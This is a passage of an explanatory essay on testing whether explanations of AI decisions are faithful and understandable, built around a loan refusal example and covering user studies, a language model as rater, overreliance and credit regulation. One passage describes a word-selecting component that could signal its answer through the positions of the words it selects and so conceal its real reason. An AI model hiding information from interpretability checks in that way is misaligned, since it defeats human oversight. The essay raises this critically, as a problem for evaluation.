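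Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.08, where the convention is 0.05). The report also seems to contain mistakes, since the printed F statistic does not match the p-value and 42.75 is above the maximum of 40 for eight statements. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but this test could at most show that people prefer a decent explanation to a poor one, not that they can tell a true explanation from a convincing false one.

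Later work has not filled the gap. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* reports an alpha of 0.746, which again measures only consistency. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies in human-computer interaction check whether a question measures what it is meant to measure. One exception is *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023), which compared answers to a new questionnaire with quantitative metrics and reported promising results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review warning that laypeople's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation, though experts' satisfaction may be more informative.

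An experiment with doctors suggests that even experts' ratings can mislead. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations that came with the advice and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant, but the participants believed that the AI had written them.

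The doctors rated each explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility. Appropriateness meant that the explanation was plausible, correct and related to the advice. The three qualities differ, since a clear explanation can be wrong, but their ratings were strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.86). Cabitza and colleagues therefore averaged them into a single quality score. They took the alpha of 0.93 as evidence of reliability, but it could also mean that all three ratings reflected the same general impression.

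The quality score correlated strongly with the doctors' trust in AI at the end (0.71) but only weakly with their trust at the start (0.27). Correct explanations did not score significantly higher than wrong ones, though with only 20 cases, the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, ratings that are more closely related to trust than to correctness are a poor way to find bad explanations.

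### Ratings from a language model

A language model can produce ratings far more cheaply than people can. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the outputs of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They prompted it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. To check the ratings, they asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about a telephone company's customer. The average ratings from the people and from the model had a correlation of 0.693 across the 32 combinations of four text explanations and eight qualities.

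This correlation could be high even if people and the language model disagree about which explanation is best, because both might give high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency whatever the explanation. An evaluator who wants to choose between explanations needs the two to rank them similarly on each quality. The correlations for individual qualities ran from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where the language model's ranking was nearly the reverse of the people's. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, so neither the perfect agreement nor the reversal is reliable.

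The faithfulness ratings have a different problem. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, the prediction and some of the input, but could not run the model that made the prediction. The prompt also named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 could have relied on the method's reputation. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.127). They correlated well with the stability of the explanations (up to 0.749), but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that SHAP may account for part of this, because it was generally more stable than LIME and got higher ratings.

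GPT-5.4 usually gave its lowest ratings when it answered as an end user. This pattern is plausible, but the comparison with people averaged ratings across all four roles, so it did not test whether real end users would agree.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen many explanations, so that researchers know where to run a human study, but not to replace people. That seems right, and even a perfect imitation of people's ratings would have the weaknesses of those ratings. A bank could not avoid the problem by giving a language model comprehension questions instead of asking it for ratings, because explanations improved models' predictions far more than people's in Hong and Roth's experiments.

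### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation is a more direct test of understanding. It works like the prediction test for self-explanations, but people predict the model's output. Some of them must predict without the explanation, for comparison, because people can often guess that a bank will refuse someone with a low income and high debt.

In the loan example, participants could read the applicant's letter and then predict what the model would decide if she had no default but everything else stayed the same. Many who read the letter that cites default and debt would probably answer "approve", although the model would still refuse her. They might also rate this letter as clear and satisfying, in which case the prediction test would reveal a failure that the ratings missed.

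But people who can predict a model may still use it badly. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. The model displayed either two features or eight. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggested that the extra information had overloaded them.

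Buçinca and colleagues had published a similar warning in 2020. They compared a proxy task, in which people predicted an AI's answers about the fat content of meals, with a real decision task, in which people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. Neither people's results on the proxy task nor their opinions of the AI predicted how well they did on the decision task.

Both studies are several years old and used simple tasks, but later work has also found that people's experience of an explanation can differ from what they learn from it. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people either a direct explanation of a causal graph or the same facts as a story. The story made readers feel more present in the situation, but its effect on their answers was much less certain. One analysis found a significant improvement, while the main one was compatible with anything from a large benefit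 to considerable harm. The graphs did not describe AI models, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations of AI systems.

### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

Prediction tests usually cover what an explanation is supposed to convey. But people also draw conclusions that the explanation does not support, and an evaluator will miss these unless the right answer to some of the questions is "cannot tell from this explanation".

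In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change with each feature. They read the displayed information well, but seldom realised when it didn't contain an answer. Four thought a negative attribution meant the applicant should raise that feature. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine inferred a feature's importance from its curve.

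The refused loan applicant would make a similar mistake if she concluded from the default's large Shapley value that clearing the default would get her the loan.

Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. One participant inferred a ranking from the curves, saw that the attribution agreed, and concluded that the curves were a good source for rankings. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that explains why the current explanation cannot answer a question and then shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation, another also used a chatbot that only described the explanation's limits, and a third used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation.

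| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits described | Limits described and second explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Anyone who always chose "cannot tell" would get every unanswerable question right, so an evaluator also has to check scores on the answerable ones. Those scores rose too, so the chatbot did not simply make people cautious. But its users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and the researchers had prepared the chatbot partly with mistakes from the interviews. Extra practice and coaching may explain some of the improvement, but they cannot explain the low scores in the first column, which matter more to evaluators.

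The experiment also gives a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings. People who learned the limits of the attribution understood it better than people who saw it alone, but rated it as less detailed. A bank that chose its letters by satisfaction ratings would have an incentive to leave the limits out.

### Decisions made with the model

A loan officer who can overrule the model must make good decisions as well as understand it. To test this, an evaluator can give officers real or realistic cases, with and without explanations, and compare how many they decide correctly. The bank needs past cases in which it knows whether the borrower repaid, which excludes most people it refused.

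Accuracy alone can hide overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. To measure it, the evaluator records the officer's own judgement before showing the advice, and includes cases where the model is wrong. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, classify every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision. The most informative cases are those where the person and the model disagree and one of them is right:

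| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Suppose that loan officers judge 100 applications. They and the model are both right in 30 cases and both wrong in 10, and the officers keep their first judgement in all of these. In 40 cases only the model is right, and in 20 only the officers are. The results might be:

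| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow right advice | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Officers follow wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The officers make two more correct decisions with explanations, but only because they have become more willing to follow the model, whether it is right or wrong. Justified trust would require them to distinguish good advice from bad, yet the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 10. If the model became less accurate, the explanations would do harm.

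Cabitza and colleagues used this kind of analysis in two experiments. One was the ECG study with 44 doctors. In the other, 12 radiologists looked at 240 knee scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the advice came with a GradCAM heatmap. In both experiments, the researchers also varied whether the doctors made a diagnosis before or after seeing the advice.

| Study and order | Readers | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
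|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, doctor first | Less experienced | 84% | 73% |
| Knee scans, doctor first | More experienced | 85% | 80% |
| Knee scans, AI first | Less experienced | 81% | 83% |
| Knee scans, AI first | More experienced | 85% | 86% |
| ECGs, doctor first | Novices | 63% | 67% |
| ECGs, doctor first | Experts | 68% | 69% |
| ECGs, AI first | Novices | 83% | 82% |
| ECGs, AI first | Experts | 82% | 82% |

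Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where explanations meant to help have no effect or do harm. Most results in the table fit the "no effect" description. The evidence that explanations reduce accuracy is weak, because the largest drop comes from only four radiologists and the overall effect of explanations was not statistically significant in either study. There is better evidence of overreliance. In both studies, when the doctors made a diagnosis first, explanations made them significantly less likely to keep a correct diagnosis after receiving wrong advice.

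These results generalise only to a limited extent. The researchers did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful, and many of the ECG explanations were wrong by design, so faithful explanations might have done better. The ECG readers also always saw the explanation last, after at least one chance to answer, so any improvement could have come partly from taking another look.

Other experiments, however, had similar results. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of 300 laypeople in which Alufaisan and colleagues found that AI advice improved decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. In a third study, explanations in a game helped beginners but had a largely negative effect on experts. In their 2026 review of this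 literature, Deng and colleagues also report that explanations may increase reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

Doctors were more accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgment, and with ECGs the difference was large. But then there is no record of what they would have decided alone, so an evaluator cannot identify individual cases of overreliance. A bank whose officers normally see the model's score first could occasionally have them judge a sample of applications before seeing it, as Cabitza and colleagues suggest for doctors. However, the officers may rely on the model more or less in this sample than they normally do.

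### Outcomes in real work

The participants in the ECG study knew they could not harm a patient. People may pay more attention when their decisions have real consequences, or less when they are busy, so the most demanding test is a trial in real work. The bank could randomly assign refused applicants to the old letter or a new one and compare what happens to the two groups.

The bank would have to choose the trial's outcome measure carefully. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against measures, such as speed, that are easy to score but do not capture the ability of interest. The number of complaints would be a bad measure, because a persuasive letter could discourage people with good grounds to object. The success rate among people who reapply could also mislead, because it would rise if the letter put off all but the richest applicants.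 It would be better to count how many of all the refused applicants corrected an error in their records, or later got a loan and repaid it.

Even a well-designed trial may not reveal why a letter worked. Speith and Langer point out that an explanation can increase trust just by making the output seem justified. If the letter doesn't work, the bank also needs to know whether applicants understood it. It can find out by asking some of them prediction questions and unanswerable questions during the trial. The answers would also show whether these quicker tests predict the outcomes that matter. If they do, the bank could use them to choose its next letter without waiting years to see whether applicants repay their loans.

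## What if an explanation is true to the model but does not help people, or the reverse?

The most faithful explanations are not always the most helpful. Tests with people are slow and expensive, but the bank can't skip its trial and only compare its letters with the model. Many developers choose between explanation methods by their faithfulness scores and never test them on users.

### What happens when an explanation gets less faithful

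In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions and controlled exactly how correct its explanations were.

Each person saw a series of jagged lines. In each line, the researchers had hidden either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily pick out the hidden one by eye. A heatmap marked where the hidden feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to examine the line under the highlighting.

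A fully correct heatmap covered the hidden feature. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy of people's predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
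|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between fully correct and 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive. The best estimate was a loss of 6.6 percentage points, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

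Baer and colleagues think these results suggest a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline would look much the same, because accuracy at 70% correctness was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further. They ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more, but a drop that large would have put accuracy below chance.

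The averages also don't show how much people differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, but some people didn't learn even when the heatmaps were fully correct.

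People who made good predictions did not always describe the AI's rule correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the true rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned a rule they could not put into words, since the lines were abstract and unfamiliar.

People judged their own understanding poorly. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was still 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although people in those groups could barely predict the AI. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not correlate when the heatmaps contained errors. A bank could not use such ratings to check whether its explanations were faithful, because the ratings seem to be informative only when the explanations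 are faithful.

The experiment covers one artificial task, one format and one kind of error. Every group received a heatmap, so the results cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. An explanation of a real model can be right about the model and wrong about the task, or the reverse.

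### Why earlier studies could not settle the question

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared existing explanation methods to see whether those with higher scores helped people more. They had 320 laypeople judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images. Three common heatmap scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the accuracy of people's judgements.

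This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems, because the three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that someone drew around the object in the picture. If the classifier relied on the background, a faithful heatmap would get a bad score.

A control group in the same study saw heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. On images from 1,000 everyday categories, they judged 72.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for people with GradCAM heatmaps and 72.4% for people with no heatmap. People could often judge these images by eye, so it made little difference whether the heatmap depended on the classifier. On dog breeds, which few laypeople can tell apart, one method that did use the classifier reduced people's accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%.

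A heatmap's connection to the model mattered more when people had to predict the classifier itself. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely between three scenarios. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heatmaps, reports that people in these experiments were worse at predicting the model when shown heatmaps unrelated to it than when shown none. But Baer and colleagues report that, among genuine methods, Colin's team found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model, and a negative link on some datasets. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods by faithfulness scores, people's ratings and people's performance, and found that no single method was best on all three.

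Heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity. A faithful but cluttered heatmap might help people less than a simpler one that is slightly wrong, and these comparisons could not separate the effect of faithfulness from that of appearance and complexity. The differences in faithfulness scores were often small.

A few experiments deliberately varied correctness, but they only compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people classified architectural styles, and the harm persisted when they later worked without the AI. Both teams measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model, so the explanations may have affected performance by changing how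 much people relied on the AI. People who know something about birds or buildings can also notice some of the errors.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the faithfulness and plausibility of language models' explanations. But the sample was small, and GPT-4o judged the plausibility. Larger models also tended to write better explanations in general, so the correlation could arise just because more capable models do better on both measures. If so, it would not help anyone decide which of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

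### Two letters that divide the criteria

An explanation will sometimes pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the bank is considering two replies to the refused applicant. The first is a letter that reads, "We refused your application because of your past default. Without it, you would have got the loan." The letter is clear and convincing, but its second sentence is false, because the model would still refuse her without the default. The second reply is a printout of every weight in the model and every step of the calculation that produced her score. It is all true, but she cannot understand it.

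### Keep the two verdicts apart

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend assessing faithfulness and plausibility separately, without treating success on one as evidence of the other. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The applicant's approval of the letter is therefore not evidence that the letter is true to the model.

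They also reject users' better decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Despite this example, people's performance is still worth measuring. The highlights help users judge whether an answer is right, but they would not help anyone predict how the answer would change if the text were different. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people had to predict what the AI would do, and their accuracy fell as the heatmaps became less correct. Success at prediction can therefore be some evidence of faithfulness, though not proof.

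More seriously, an explanation can be faithful and still tell people nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second component sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component had no other input. But the first component could determine the answer and signal it through its selection, for example by selecting words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for another.

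To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained another model to guess a system's answer from the positions of the selected words, without the words. On a dataset of news articles with four possible answers, this model was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. Nothing in the systems' design prevented them from using such a code, though this result does not prove that they did.

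The first component can also hide the real reason. In an invented film review, the writer mentions Iran and is disappointed that the film is so short. The first component classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes only the word "disappointed" to the second component. The second component does rely on "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

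Jacovi and Goldberg propose "aligned faithfulness", which requires the system to work in the way that people will assume when they see the explanation. They do not conclude that explanations should be more plausible, and they point out that an explainer may want to persuade people who want to understand the decision. One design that meets their standard makes the decision from the whole input, selects some evidence afterwards, and checks that this evidence alone leads to the same decision. The selected evidence then supports the decision, but may not be everything the model used. Under this design, the bank could cite low income and high debt, which together are enough for a refusal, but it could not cite the default alone, because the default is not enough by itself.

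This revision makes the two verdicts harder to keep apart, because an evaluator has to ask people what they would assume when they see an explanation. Keeping the verdicts strictly separate describes each of the two letters correctly, but the bank still would not know what to send.

### Require a minimum of faithfulness

The bank could instead reject any explanation that is not faithful enough, then choose the most useful of the rest. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg called perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to work out when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. They suggested the answer might differ between tasks, or between kinds of input to the same model.

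*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Its software displays rules extracted from a model alongside several attributions, so that experts can investigate disagreements. On a German credit dataset, this revealed discrepancies that a single method would have hidden. Only three specialists evaluated the software, and the one without a background in XAI found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions.

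To set a minimum, the bank has to decide what to measure. If it tests whether the default alone keeps the score high (sufficiency) and accepts a drop of up to 0.5, the false letter passes. The same letter fails if the bank instead tests whether removing the default lowers the score (comprehensiveness) and requires a drop of at least 0.3. Shanklin and colleagues show that such choices matter in real lending. They examined a procedure the industry has proposed for writing refusal notices and found that the lending setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

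For this letter, the bank can avoid the problem by testing the sentence it wants to send. It replaces the default, runs the model and finds that the applicant would still be refused. Setting a minimum accuracy is harder for an explanation that is only partly right, such as a heatmap. Baer and colleagues could not tell whether people learn less from a heatmap that is 85% correct, and a figure for overlapping regions on a line would not apply to a loan model anyway. An average can also hide individual errors, since a method that is right for 95 of 100 applicants is wrong for the other five.

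The printout easily passes any minimum for faithfulness, so this rule selects it if no other candidate passes. The bank therefore also needs a minimum for usefulness.

### Let the purpose decide

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation method as a means to an end. Evaluators should first decide what they want to explain, to whom and why, and then use a method if and only if it serves that end.

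A loan applicant with no knowledge of machine learning who asks why she was refused needs a general account of how the input led to the output, not a printout of the model's internal calculations. An auditor who wants to reproduce the calculation needs the printout. The person's role alone does not determine which explanation they need, because an applicant with an interest in machine learning might want both.

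An explanation can also suit one purpose better than another. Buchholz argues that a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can help an applicant contest a decision. It is less suitable as advice on how to get the loan later, because it ignores the other effects of the changes she makes.

The false letter is a harder case for the account. The letter clearly fails if its purpose is to tell the applicant what would have got her the loan. But the bank might want to reduce complaints, and a convincing false letter could do that very well. Buchholz uses "explanation" for whatever an explanation method produces, whether or not it deserves the name, so the definition does not exclude false explanations.

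Buchholz could reply that an explanation is meant to improve what someone believes or understands, whatever else it is for. In one of his examples, Anne wants to have only true beliefs. She thinks a lender refused her because her salary is too low, when two digits of her salary were swapped on the form. A letter confirming her mistaken belief would not serve her end. This reply works if the applicant's ends take priority over the bank's, but the principle that means should fit ends does not establish that they do. An explanation's purpose can determine which truths it should contain, but we need another argument for why it should contain only truths.

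### Require both kinds of test

In October 2026, Naveed and colleagues proposed a standard of "double accountability" for explanations. An explanation should let people understand and check how the model makes decisions, which they call model-fit. It should also connect the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess, which they call world-fit. They want evaluators to run stress tests against the model and also test whether users can work out why the evidence supports the decision, and contest the decision when it does not.

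The false letter fails the first test and the printout fails the second, so the bank would send neither. That is sensible, but the proposal includes no way to choose if every available explanation fails one of the tests.

World-fit is also ambiguous when the model is flawed. "The classifier called this a wolf because of the snow" is a true explanation of a bad decision. If world-fit requires the evidence to justify the decision, this explanation fails and the fault stays hidden. It passes if users only need to be able to assess the evidence, since anyone can see that snow is a bad reason. Naveed and colleagues want users to be able to contest decisions, which suggests the second reading.

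Their own study does not meet the standard they propose. They acknowledge that they measured only people's perceptions and did not check whether the explanations were faithful to the fake-review detector. The ratings of satisfaction and understandability were also hard to tell apart, with a correlation of about 0.99. Because the explanations were built from cues that people expect, they could seem convincing even if the detector did not use those cues.

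### Separate five criteria

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* divides quality more finely. It proposes what it calls Explanatory AI, which would typically use generative models to help people make sense of a recommendation and act on it. Such a system could explain another model's decision or work alone, drawing on documents and professional knowledge. The paper gives five criteria for its explanations, and the loan example shows how one could fail each of them:

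| Criterion | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the recipient? | The letter contains only internal codes |
| Fidelity | Does it match the model or sources it claims to represent? | The letter says that the applicant would have got the loan without the default |
| Truthfulness | Are its facts correct? | The letter cites a default in her file that belongs to someone else |
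| Domain validity | Does it agree with accepted professional knowledge? | The letter says that high debt makes a loan easier to repay |
| Actionability | Does it support a responsible, informed decision? | The letter names nothing that she could check or change |

The false letter is plausible but has poor fidelity. It may also have domain validity, since lenders do regard a past default as a good reason for refusal. The printout has fidelity but is neither plausible nor actionable. Under the paper's rules, an explanation may leave out details but must never give reasons that the model or sources do not support. When the stakes are high, fidelity, truthfulness and domain validity are all mandatory, and the explanation may leave out less.

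Two of these mandatory criteria can seem to conflict. If the bank's model counted low debt against applicants, a faithful letter would have to give low debt as a reason, which no lender would accept. The bank could satisfy both criteria only by reporting the reason and adding that it is a bad one. Such a letter would help the applicant contest the decision, but few banks would want to write it.

Explanatory AI may also add information that was not part of the original decision. One of the six AI experts interviewed for the paper distinguished correct additions from false ones. For example, a letter could correctly add that debts are harder to repay on a low income. Other experts warned that a generative model's explanations may be made up, match what people want to hear, or be so far removed from the original model that nobody can trace where a statement came from. One of them thought a false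 explanation could be fatal in medicine.

Accurate background added to an explanation can still mislead. An applicant who found a paragraph in her refusal letter on why lenders worry about past defaults would probably take it as the reason for her refusal, even if the paragraph matched its sources, stated only facts and agreed with professional practice. The bank would have to state clearly which sentences describe the model's decision and which give background, then check that applicants notice the difference.

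The paper does not show how well this would work. It presents mock-ups, not a tested system, and draws on existing literature, the expert interviews and fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany. The nursing staff wanted help with their own tasks and never asked how an algorithm works. Someone contesting a refusal has more reason to care about what the model did.

### Which failure is worse?

Neither letter is acceptable, but the false one is usually more dangerous because the applicant cannot tell that it is wrong. She might spend months getting the default removed from her record and then be refused again. With the printout, she knows that she cannot read it, so she can ask for something clearer or show it to an adviser.

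Experiments with heatmaps also suggest that people are bad at noticing false or misleading explanations. In a test described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), fifty people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. The researchers already knew roughly the right answer. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares some heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. The outlines can look meaningful even though an edge detector needs neither a trained model nor its training data.

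*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that overly complex explanations, like unfaithful ones, can make people distrust outputs that would have helped them. One of its examples of a bad explanation lists every available feature, although most had no effect on the decision. A bank could also use a very long explanation to hide a reason for its decision.

The best argument for using a false explanation is that it can lead to better decisions, as the highlighted words did in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Those highlights helped only because they revealed when the system was likely to be right, which a confidence score could convey without a false claim about which words mattered. The review of heatmap research cites a study in which confidence scores, unlike heatmaps, helped people adjust how much they agreed with the AI. If a false explanation is useful, developers should find out why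 and look for an honest way to provide the same benefit.

The bank can do something similar with its two letters. The applicant wants to know what would have got her the loan, so the bank can search the model's scores for a short, true answer: "Even with your default and debt, you would have been approved if your income had been as high as our reference applicant's." This is as easy to read as the false letter, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. The bank still has to check what applicants conclude from it, since some might assume any pay rise would be enough.

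A more complex model may have no short description that is true of the whole decision. The bank can then make a narrower claim, such as how one change would affect one applicant's result, and tell her that other facts also affected it. She would understand only part of the decision, but what she learned would be true.

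## How would one verify and validate an explanation in practice?

A lender's explanations have to be both true to the model and intelligible, because several laws and standards call for both. These give little guidance on how to test for either, so the lender has to turn them into its own checks.

### US notices of credit refusal

A US lender's duty to give reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the notice may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, and may not replace it with a more plausible one.

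The requirements for intelligibility are weaker. According to the interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but there is no fixed limit. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling her whether she has lived at her address for too short a time.

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes behind these notices. One is to discourage discrimination, since a lender who must state the basis of a decision is less likely to base it on race or sex. This only works if the stated reasons are true. The other is to educate applicants, so they can see where they fell short, improve their applications or correct errors. This requires reasons that are true and understandable.

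On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons in refusal notices applies in full to decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, that removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It keeps the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on October 29 that challenges three of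 the changes, none of which concerns the notices.

### European rules

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

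This ruling excludes both the false letter and the unreadable printout. The court suggested something close to a true statement of what a higher income would have changed.

The EU AI Act sets different explanation requirements for different readers. Under Article 13, organisations that use high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Annex IV, the technical file that providers prepare for the authorities includes the system's "general logic". Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale quotes Annex IV and Article 86 from the text as amended in July 2026.

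Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, read the original proposal for the Act as aiming both to help users and to let others check compliance. They argue that measures of explainability should suit the goals of different audiences and give reproducible results, and they worry that subjective evaluations would not be reproducible. That is a good reason to distrust satisfaction ratings, but studies with people are still useful when they test for right and wrong answers, because other researchers can repeat those tests.

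According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, so Article 13 and Annex IV apply to the bank's model from then. The postponement may not cover Article 86, which is in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026.

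### Standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates truth from intelligibility most clearly. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) requires a system to:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation);
- make them understandable to the intended audience (meaningful);
- correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
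- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

The principles are voluntary and do not say how accurate or how meaningful an explanation must be.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches to explainability for different stakeholders and their objectives. It can help the bank choose a method, but the bank still has to show that its letter is true and that applicants understand it.

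### Step 1: state what the letter explains, to whom and why

The bank could test its letter in six steps. The first is to write down what the letter explains, who will read it and what its purpose is. This letter explains why one version of the model refused one application, not the applicant's real chance of repaying. The reader is the applicant, who has no training in machine learning. The purpose is to let her check the facts that counted against her and to tell her what would have led to approval.

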